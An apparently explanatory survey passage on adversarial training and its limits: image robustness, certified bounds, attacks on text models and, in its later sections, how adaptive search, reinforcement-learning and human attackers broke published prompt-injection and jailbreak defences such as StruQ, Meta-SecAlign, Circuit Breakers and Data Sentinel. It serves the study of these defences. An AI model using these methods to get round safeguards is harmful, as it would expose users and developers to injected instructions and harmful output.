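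In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Daniel Kang and colleagues built attacks from simulated fog, snow and image compression, among other things, to study robustness when the developer doesn't know the attack type in advance. Training against one or several kinds of distortion did not make networks robust to kinds missing from training. But RobustBench cites work in which training on $\ell_p$ balls, the family that includes $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, helped against some unseen perturbations, so the amount of transfer varies. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites MultiRobustBench, a benchmark of many attack types, in which every defended model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. In *Auto-ART*'s own tests of ten models, accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower when the attacker could choose among several norms.

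### What does the training cost?

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Counting passes through the network would give eleven, but a search step takes less computation than a full training step because it doesn't need gradients for the parameters. Larger networks and data sets increase the total further. They estimate that training their record CIFAR-10 network, which sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, took more than a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama 7B, an early language model from Meta.

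Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost 7.9 points of accuracy, from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet where he could match the architecture exactly. Many of the robust models had extra training data, so the true loss may be higher. The gap between the most robust CIFAR-10 model and the best ordinary model of any design is 5.9 points.

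Small networks lose more accuracy when trained with PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks this way on MNIST, the networks learned to give the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked well. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it has to keep a whole region around each image on the correct side. On CIFAR-10, making the PGD-trained network ten times as wide raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its robust accuracy by only about two points.

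Training for too long can also reduce robustness. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training, soon after the developer first reduces the size of the updates, and then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Unlike the sudden collapse in FGSM training, this decline is gradual and happens with a strong search. They found that stopping at the peak gave about as much robustness as most of the newer algorithms did. The RobustBench list from late 2020 fits this claim, with their model at 53.42% and TRADES, a well-known method that changes the training loss, at 53.08%. The comparison is uneven, though, because their network was twice as wide as the one used for TRADES.

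One likely cause is memorisation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that deep networks can fit an entire training set even when its labels are random. A network can therefore learn to withstand attacks on its training images in ways that don't carry over to new images. When data is scarce, adversarial training may even leave a network less robust than it would have been without it. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) demonstrates this for a class of perturbations that people can see, and finds that the training helps once there is enough data.

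### Can anyone rule out a missed attack?

However thorough a search is, it only shows that the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss it found. Certified training works from the other side. The developer computes a number that the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere in the threat set and trains the network to lower that number:

$$\text{loss found by search}\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L\;\le\;\text{certified bound}.$$

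If the bound is low enough to rule out an error, no attack in $S$ can succeed on that input. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang published a training method of this kind in 2018, as did Wong and Kolter.

The simplest way to get a bound is to track the range of every unit in the network. Suppose $\delta$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and two hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\delta)$. The network subtracts both from 1.5, and its answer is right if the result is positive. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound allows for both to be 1 at once and puts the lowest score at −0.5. But one of them is always zero, so the score never falls below 0.5 and no attack exists, though the bound is too loose to prove it. Certified training would change the weights until the bound was positive too, and such changes can reduce accuracy. In a deep network, the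 ranges can widen from layer to layer, which makes the bound even looser.

Randomised smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input many times and returns the network's most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the network gives this answer with probability $p>\tfrac12$, no perturbation shorter than

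$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome of the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. That covers the usual $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 but guarantees only about 2.7 levels if the attacker can change every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image. In practice, the developer estimates $p$ from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

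A network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack can differ because the certificate's bounds are weak, because the attacks missed some adversarial examples, or both. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under attack and refers readers elsewhere for certified defences.

### Who chooses the threat set?

A certificate gives no guarantee against attacks outside the threat set, which someone has to define. One can therefore object that robust optimization only replaces the task of listing every attack with the task of describing everything an attacker can do, and the developer may fail at that too. The results on rotations support this objection, and Engstrom and colleagues call for broader notions of similarity between images. A threat set can also be too large. Bartoldson and colleagues consider the standard $\ell_\infty$ formulation flawed because it counts a network as wrong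 even when the attack has changed an image so that people would also label it differently.

The objection is right that training can't make up for a badly chosen threat set. But describing a set is much easier than listing its members, since a rule as short as "8 levels per colour value" covers all of them. The description also makes the claim of robustness testable, because a successful perturbation within the set shows that the network fails on that image. Mądry and colleagues invited others to look for such perturbations by publishing their code and a challenge.

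Sometimes the description of the allowed perturbations is enough to refute a robustness claim, without running another attack. Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.7$, testing only with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell such images apart, so the true robust accuracy had to be far below 70%.

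## Did text models trained on known attacks withstand modified ones?

If an attacker can change each colour value in an image only slightly, most of the allowed changes leave the picture looking the same to a person. Text has no equivalent limit because words are discrete, so an attacker can't shift one slightly. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, point out that readers can see any change to a text. An edit also has to leave the right answer unchanged, and Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, note that most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

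Before chat models, researchers therefore built threat sets for text from lists and rules covering synonyms, misspellings or added sentences. These sets are easy to get wrong. Ivgi and Berant found that one popular synonym attack replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. A defender also can't just treat all similar words as the same word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) that linking every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, would merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group, including both "good" and "terrible".

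### A distractor at the end of the paragraph

Jia and Liang attacked question-answering models using SQuAD, a set of about 108,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Their attack, AddSent, leaves the existing sentences unchanged and appends one that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, a program changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", picks the fake answer "Central Park" from a short list, and produces the statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, correct the grammar in up to five versions, and AddSent uses the version on which the model scores worst.

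AddSent cut the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the right one, from 0 to 100. People dropped from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that came from ordinary mistakes, which also lower the score when a test keeps the worst of five results. With one distractor chosen at random, people scored 89.2.

Jia and Liang then retrained one of the models, BiDAF, on the original data plus a distractor for every training example, leaving out the crowdworkers' corrections to save money. The program generated these distractors without querying the model, so the attack set was fixed. To test the retrained model, Jia and Liang also made a variant of the attack, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses a different list of fake answers.

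| Test | F1, original training data | F1, distractors added to training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised the model's score by 35.6 points against the attack used in training, but by only 4.9 against the variant. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Both rules worked on every altered paragraph in the training data without requiring the model to understand the question. Image networks trained on FGSM examples had likewise fitted the pattern that FGSM produces.

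Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed the two cues. They put each training distractor at a random place in the paragraph and drew its fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the same type. With a stronger model than BiDAF, they got these F1 scores:

| Training distractors | Unaltered | At the end | At the start | At the start, new fake answers |
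| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| At the end, fixed fake answers | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| Random place, varied fake answers | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

The position of the distractor mattered most. When Wang and Bansal varied only the position and kept the fixed fake answers, the model scored 73.65 on the last test. Their method nearly closed the gap that Jia and Liang had found, although it is still data augmentation, with no search during training. It worked because they knew which cues the first model had relied on and could randomise them.

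But all of these tests build the distractor the same way. Jia and Liang had a stronger attack, AddAny, which searches for ten words that confuse the model, whether or not they form a sentence. At each position it tries 20 common words and all the words in the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected score most. AddAny cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. Wang and Bansal did not test against it. AddAny also has to be run anew on each model tested. BiDAF scored 4.8 on word sequences found for it but 57.1 on sequences found for another model, so reusing old sequences would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

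Other researchers tried gradient-based adversarial training on the same task. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its word vector, and a developer can use gradients to search for the small shift in these vectors that raises the loss most. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) concludes that this training improves ordinary accuracy but isn't designed to defend against distractors. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about 5% in F1 on AddSent. A modest effect is expected, since small shifts in existing words and the addition of a whole new sentence belong to different threat sets.

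### Translation models and misspelled words

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models on one kind of spelling noise and tested them on others. They swapped two neighbouring letters in the middle of each word, scrambled all of its letters, or replaced one letter with one from an adjacent key. They also collected natural errors from sources such as Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and replaced words with their misspelled versions wherever they had one. For each kind of noise, they made one fixed noisy copy of the training data. The scores below are for a French-to-English model that reads words letter by letter. They are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

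| Training text | Clean | Swap | Scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Scramble | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scramble, keyboard and natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

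Training on scrambled words also protected against swaps, which makes sense because scrambling can produce a swap, but training on swaps did not protect against scrambling. Training on scrambling, keyboard errors or natural errors alone gave no useful protection against the other two, and training on scrambled words even lowered the score on keyboard errors from 8.26 to 3.11. Training on a mixture of all three gave good scores on each but lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points.

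Natural errors were the hardest to anticipate. A model that Belinkov and Bisk trained on both scrambled words and keyboard errors scored 18.71 on natural errors, barely above the 17.42 of a model trained on clean text. In a sample of about 40 natural errors in German, they found that 34% came from the sound of the word and 32% were missing letters, which none of their synthetic noises produces. A model trained on natural errors scored 36.00, but even this may overstate its robustness, because the training and test texts drew their misspellings from the same collection.

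Better synthetic noise helps to some extent. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used a mix of synthetic errors that included inserted letters, and recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural errors. The same mix had no significant effect on MTNT, a separate benchmark of noisy text. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that newer translation models and large language models withstand many kinds of noise far better than older models do, although the developers of the open models had used no technique meant for this. In all these experiments the errors occurred by chance or by rule, so the scores don't measure how the models would do if an attacker chose the typos.

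### Augmentation and worst-case training on the same word substitutions

Jia and colleagues compared data augmentation with worst-case training on models that classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker may replace each word of a review with one of up to eight similar words, so the median review has $10^{31}$ permitted versions. For augmentation, they added four random versions of every review to the training data. For worst-case training, they minimised a provable upper bound on the loss over all permitted versions. They tested both methods by searching the permitted versions for ones that the model misclassified.

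The attack on the trained models used a genetic algorithm, which keeps 60 altered versions of an IMDB review and combines and mutates the most promising ones over 40 rounds. The same comparison was run on SNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence there. The table gives accuracy for a convolutional network on IMDB and for a simpler model, which adds up word vectors, on SNLI.

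| Data | Training | Under genetic attack | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | Augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| | Worst-case bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | Augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| | Worst-case bound | 75.0% | 72.7% |

True robust accuracy lies between the two columns. For the IMDB network with worst-case training, the columns differ by less than a percentage point. The augmented network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, since a better attack might find more errors. The two methods' results were much closer on SNLI, probably because the attacker can change only one sentence, whereas an IMDB review can run to hundreds of words. Augmentation still didn't reach high accuracy under attack when Jia and colleagues used up to 64 random copies per review.

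A small example shows how a bound can cover so many versions. Suppose a model gives every word a number, adds the numbers up, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. The attacker's choices for different words don't interfere with each other, so the lowest total is the sum of the lowest values:

$$\min_{\tilde x}\sum_i s(\tilde x_i)=\sum_i\min_{w\in S_i}s(w),$$

where $s(w)$ is the number for word $w$ and $S_i$ contains the words allowed at position $i$. With 33 words and nine options for each, counting the original word, there are about $3\times10^{31}$ versions, but finding the worst one takes only 297 look-ups.

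Now suppose that at each position one option in nine lowers the total by 0.1 and the other eight leave it unchanged, and that the review starts at 1.45. The attacker needs 15 harmful words to cause an error and can use up to 33. A random version contains fewer than four on average and reaches 15 in fewer than one in a million draws, so augmentation would almost never show the model a version it gets wrong.

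In a real network the words interact, so Jia and colleagues track the range of values each unit can take, as developers do for image classifiers. For each coordinate of the word vectors, they take the smallest and largest value among the permitted words, which gives a box containing all their vectors. They then carry these ranges through the network to the loss. The boxes also contain points that match no word, which loosens the bound. To keep the boxes tight, they apply a learned transformation to the word vectors before computing the ranges. Without this step, certified accuracy on IMDB never exceeded 52.2%.

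Worst-case training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Worst-case training almost eliminated errors that required the attacker to change many words, and the attacks that still succeeded mostly changed only a couple. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) later extended certificates to BERT, a much larger language model, by taking a vote over random word substitutions.

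### Does it help to recompute the substitutions during training?

Jia and colleagues did not try adversarial training, because running a search at every training step would have been too slow. Ivgi and Berant tried it on two sets of film reviews and a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared it with the usual practice of training on a set of attacks computed once against a finished model. They also tried adding random substitutions without running an attack.

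Four to eight random substitutions per example gave at least as much robustness as the one-off attacks computed against an earlier model, and made training about ten times faster. When Ivgi and Berant recomputed the attacks against the current model at each step, robust accuracy rose substantially on all three data sets. This training took a lot of computation because the search could use up to 1,000 passes through the model for a single example. They also tested with the same two attacks they had used in training, so a different search might have found more errors.

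There is some evidence that the choice of training attack matters. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020), a film-review classifier retrained on examples from a genetic attack could not withstand a second attack that produces more fluent text, whereas training on the fluent attack made the genetic one less successful. Researchers also continue to improve these attacks. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) use word vectors in a genetic attack to choose replacements closer in meaning to the original.

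Random tests can also miss failures in text models. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) estimates that for 90.66% of the inputs it examined, well-trained models withstand a random substitution more than 90% of the time. It also finds that almost every input has harmful substitutions, but that they make up a very small share of the possible ones.

### Asking people to fool the model, round after round

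People can find attacks that no synonym list contains. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write sentences that would fool a model on the same task as SNLI. Each worker saw a passage and a required answer, then wrote a sentence for which that answer was correct. If the model got it right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers checked the sentences that had fooled the model. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and had workers try to fool it.

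The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted groups of models based on RoBERTa, its successor. BERT's scores on each round's test set are below. The first score is zero because that set contains only sentences that had fooled this model. Guessing would give 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing data sets | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
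| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Training on a round's data greatly improved the model's score on sentences from that round, but raised its score on the next round's sentences by only about four points. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out sentences from round 2 rose from 26.1% to 42.9%, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more data.

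The models became harder to fool. On Wikipedia passages, the share of sentences that caused a confirmed error fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third, and the average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 7.4. Some of this improvement came from the switch to RoBERTa. Untrained writers could still fool the third-round models with about one sentence in fourteen. No one attacked the model trained on all three rounds.

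In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues collected data for 20 rounds on just ten passages. One group of workers wrote sentences without seeing a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. The second group thus produced a fixed attack set, while the third did the job of the inner search in adversarial training. The researchers then trained a model on each group's data and tested it on about 1,000 sentences written by experts who were not trying to fool any model.

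After four rounds, training on the ordinary data gave the best accuracy. After 20, the data collected against the updated model gave the best accuracy, at 84.4%, followed by the data collected against the fixed model and then the ordinary data. The best model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the ordinary data. Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much to collect. The advantage seems to come partly from variety, since the workers who faced the updated model wrote longer, more complex and less repetitive sentences.

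The model's accuracy was still almost nine points below human accuracy of 93.2%, although it had been trained on about 700 sentences for each passage. Workers fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on, but they could still do it in round 20, for example with a sentence about how many uncles and aunts Michael Faraday had.

The gains did not extend to other passages. Earlier, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) had randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on a varied collection of questions from other domains. Wallace and colleagues hoped that many more rounds would help with this, but on two test sets with different passages, the final models from all three groups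 scored about the same as the model they had started from.

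## How do language models trained on known attacks fare against adaptive attackers?

People who attack a language model through jailbreaks or prompt injection can write whatever they like. Developers have nevertheless trained models on collected or automatically generated attacks, and have often tested them on similar ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew the defence and could keep trying. These attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

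| How the defence works | Defences | Attack success rate, main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Trains the model | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% to 94% |
| Runs a hidden test for interference | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; every case tested for Data Sentinel |

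### How the three trained defences work

A language model normally receives the developer's instructions and any outside data as one continuous text. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts them in separate sections marked by reserved symbols, and filters those symbols out of the data so that an attacker cannot forge a boundary. The model is then trained on ordinary examples and on examples with an instruction planted in the data section, which the correct answer ignores. Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on the two open models tested after this training, Llama and Mistral.

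Attacks that search for a successful prompt did better, even in the developers' own tests. On Llama, StruQ's training reduced the success rate of TAP, in which one language model writes and refines attacks on another, from 97% to 9%. It reduced the success rate of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the model's gradients to choose the word fragments of an added string, only from 97% to 58%. The training had included neither attack, and the StruQ team wrote that their system was not yet fully secure.

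An overlapping team, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained larger models to prefer one answer over another. Each training input $x$ combines a task, some data and an instruction planted in the data, which the developers draw at random from another example. The preferred answer $y_w$ is what the original model writes when it gets the task without the planted instruction. The rejected answer $y_l$ is what it writes when it gets the planted instruction alone. Let $r(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, divided by the probability that the original model gives to it. Training then minimises

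$$\ln\!\Big(1+\big(r(y_l)/r(y_w)\big)^{\beta}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. It falls as the new model leans further towards the preferred answer than the original did.

In an earlier version of the method, *SecAlign* (2024), the planted instruction always came at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that a large model trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even if it was the user's own request. Question-answering models trained on distractors at the end of a paragraph had learned almost the same rule. The remedy was also almost the same, as the developers moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and calendars, works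 with data that may contain injections. On this benchmark, the change raised the share of ordinary tasks that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are both forms of data augmentation, because their developers never search for injections that the current model handles badly. The injections vary widely in content, but Meta-SecAlign's training presents them in only two templates.

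Circuit Breakers, by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tries to avoid the problem of listing attacks. The training data consists largely of harmful answers, often with the user's request removed. As a model writes such an answer, its layers compute long lists of numbers, its internal representations. Training pushes these away from what they were in the original model, while keeping the representations of harmless text $x_r$ where they were:

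$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-\mathrm{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|_2 .$$

For a harmful text $x_s$, the first term starts at its maximum because the old and new representations are identical, and it reaches zero once they are at right angles. The weight $c_s$ shrinks during training while $c_r$ grows. A model trained this way tends to stop or produce nonsense when it begins a harmful answer.

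Zou and colleagues argue that the representation behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that produced it, so developers need to cover only a well-defined set of outputs, not every possible input. Their results on attacks absent from training supported this. Across ten tests, the average attack success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. But they chose their method's settings using static attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attacks that also supplied the tests.

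### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as one loop that proposes candidate texts, scores them, keeps the best and uses those to propose the next ones. The four families of attack differ mainly in what proposes the candidates.

Gradient attacks work like PGD, but are harder to run on text because words are discrete. One such attack, GCG, as originally described, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 word fragments. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used one only against RPO, a defence that optimises a protective prompt.

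In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. After 32 sessions on a test case, the researchers train the attacking model to write more texts like those that scored well. They also give it the methods section of the paper that described the defence. In the search attack, the attacking model isn't trained further. It rewrites earlier attempts, a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the loop may query the target up to 800 times per test case.

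For the fourth family, they held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent work and revise their text after each failure.

Nasr and colleagues consider attackers who know everything about the model, including its parameters, attackers who see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and attackers who see only its final output. The reinforcement-learning attack mostly used output probabilities in its scores, and the search attack on detectors used the detectors' confidence scores. In every case they assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They don't count a defence as secure in the way that encryption is if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it within a day.

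### What search did to the trained defences

| Defence | Hand-written or template attacks, developers' test | GCG, developers' test | Nasr and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StruQ | under 2% | 58% | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% | 47.1% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.0% | 2.5% | 100% |

GCG, a generic gradient search that nobody had tailored to StruQ or Meta-SecAlign, succeeded against them about half the time (middle column). Their near-zero attack success rates were therefore already misleading before Nasr and colleagues' stronger attacks. (The Meta-SecAlign figures come from different benchmarks, AgentDojo for the templates and a set of general instructions for GCG.) Against Circuit Breakers, GCG succeeded only 2.5% of the time, which would have looked like strong evidence of robustness to anyone who took GCG for the strongest attack available.

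The effect of training can be examined most closely in Meta-SecAlign, because Nasr and colleagues also attacked Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers started from. Their static test used a single template on 80 AgentDojo cases, which may be why Meta-SecAlign scored 5% there rather than 2%.

| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
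| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Training prevented six-sevenths of the static attack's successes but almost none of the search's. The search took longer after training, but a median of 37 queries is no great obstacle. That median excludes the searches that failed.

Language models also judge whether HarmBench attacks have worked, and an attacker can fool the judge without getting anything harmful from the target. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand, which makes their 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers more credible. Zou and colleagues had tested an easier kind of attack, which directly changes the numbers that represent each word. They reported a success rate of 9.6% for Llama and called the attack unrealistically strong, since a user can only type words. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, a year before Nasr and colleagues'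 result, Schwinn (2024) reached 100% with a few simple changes to this attack, but acknowledged that the result might not carry over to realistic attackers. Nasr and colleagues used ordinary text, so that reservation doesn't apply to their attack.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

A developer can leave the model alone and train a second, smaller one to spot attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all classifiers that their developers trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google has not published how its Model Armor works. Nasr and colleagues put each in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo:

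| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Search attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |

PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Some of its resistance may come from flagging too much text, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the resistance would last if the detector were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate. PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the static attack. Successful attacks often looked like routine office notes, which a detector can't flag without also flagging many real ones. Nasr and colleagues still regard detectors as useful against unskilled attackers.

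Data Sentinel is a more interesting case for the difference between fixed and searched attacks because its developers used a minimax objective to train a detector to withstand injections that adapt to it. The detector has to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and if it fails, the system treats the text as an attack. The developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, whether they came from hand-made adaptive rules or from GCG.

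This check detects texts that distract a model from repeating a key, but a text can leave that ability intact while changing how the model interprets its real task. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find texts that pass the check and make the main model do a different task. They succeeded in every case, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. Training with a minimax objective gives no protection against attacks that the training search never produces, just as training on pixel changes did little against rotations.

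The early attempts to attack Data Sentinel all scored low. The first few partial successes came midway through the attack's training, and it improved quickly after that. A tester who had stopped before those successes would have reported a robust defence.

MELON, the other defence with a hidden test, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the outside text probably caused them. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about MELON and in 95% when it had information about how MELON works.

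### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios, each combining an AgentDojo task with a particular model and defence. In every scenario at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. However, hundreds of people may have tried a scenario, while the search had a single run, and several independent runs would probably have done better. Among the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

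Most individual attempts failed. In the challenge with MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. But attackers can try many times. At a 2.4% success rate, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 70% of the time, and people who learn from their failures should need fewer attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The detector is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so differences in who took part and how hard they tried probably affected these rates more than the defence did.

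### What adaptation adds

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* that a generic optimised attack and one designed for a particular defence can have very different success rates. They tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections that try to make an agent harm its user or leak private data. The agents used two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. Adaptive attacks with full access to the models and defences succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence.

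One of the eight defences filtered out text with improbable word sequences, which are typical of GCG's output. It caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings, but only 1% when Zhan and colleagues used a search that also aimed for natural wording. On the Vicuna agent, attacks succeeded 24% of the time with the ordinary strings and 76% with the adapted ones. Both attacks were optimised, so the difference comes from taking the defence into account. Similarly, a trained detector recognised 61% of the benchmark's original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

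Zhan and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent's model on attacks. They ran the attacks against the original model, discarded those that succeeded, and trained on the ones it resisted and its correct responses to them. Robust optimization would have kept the successful attacks. On Vicuna, this training still lowered the success rate of the original attacks from 56% to 12%. Adding strings optimised with GCG raised the rate above 50% again. That was lower than the rate against the other defences, partly because the researchers had optimised the strings only for the agent's first action and some data thefts required two actions.

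Static attacks succeeded against the Llama agent only 9% of the time with no defence, yet adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each defence tried on it. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, where the static attack had a 0% success rate and search had 75%. A low static rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, even when the test is new to the developers, because the model may resist the usual injections for reasons unrelated to the defence. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no combinations of defences and no attackers with limited access. Nasr and colleagues did test combinations, and against Meta-SecAlign with PIGuard the static attack had a 0% success rate, while search had 64% with a median of 93 queries.

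### Did training on fixed attacks cause the failures?

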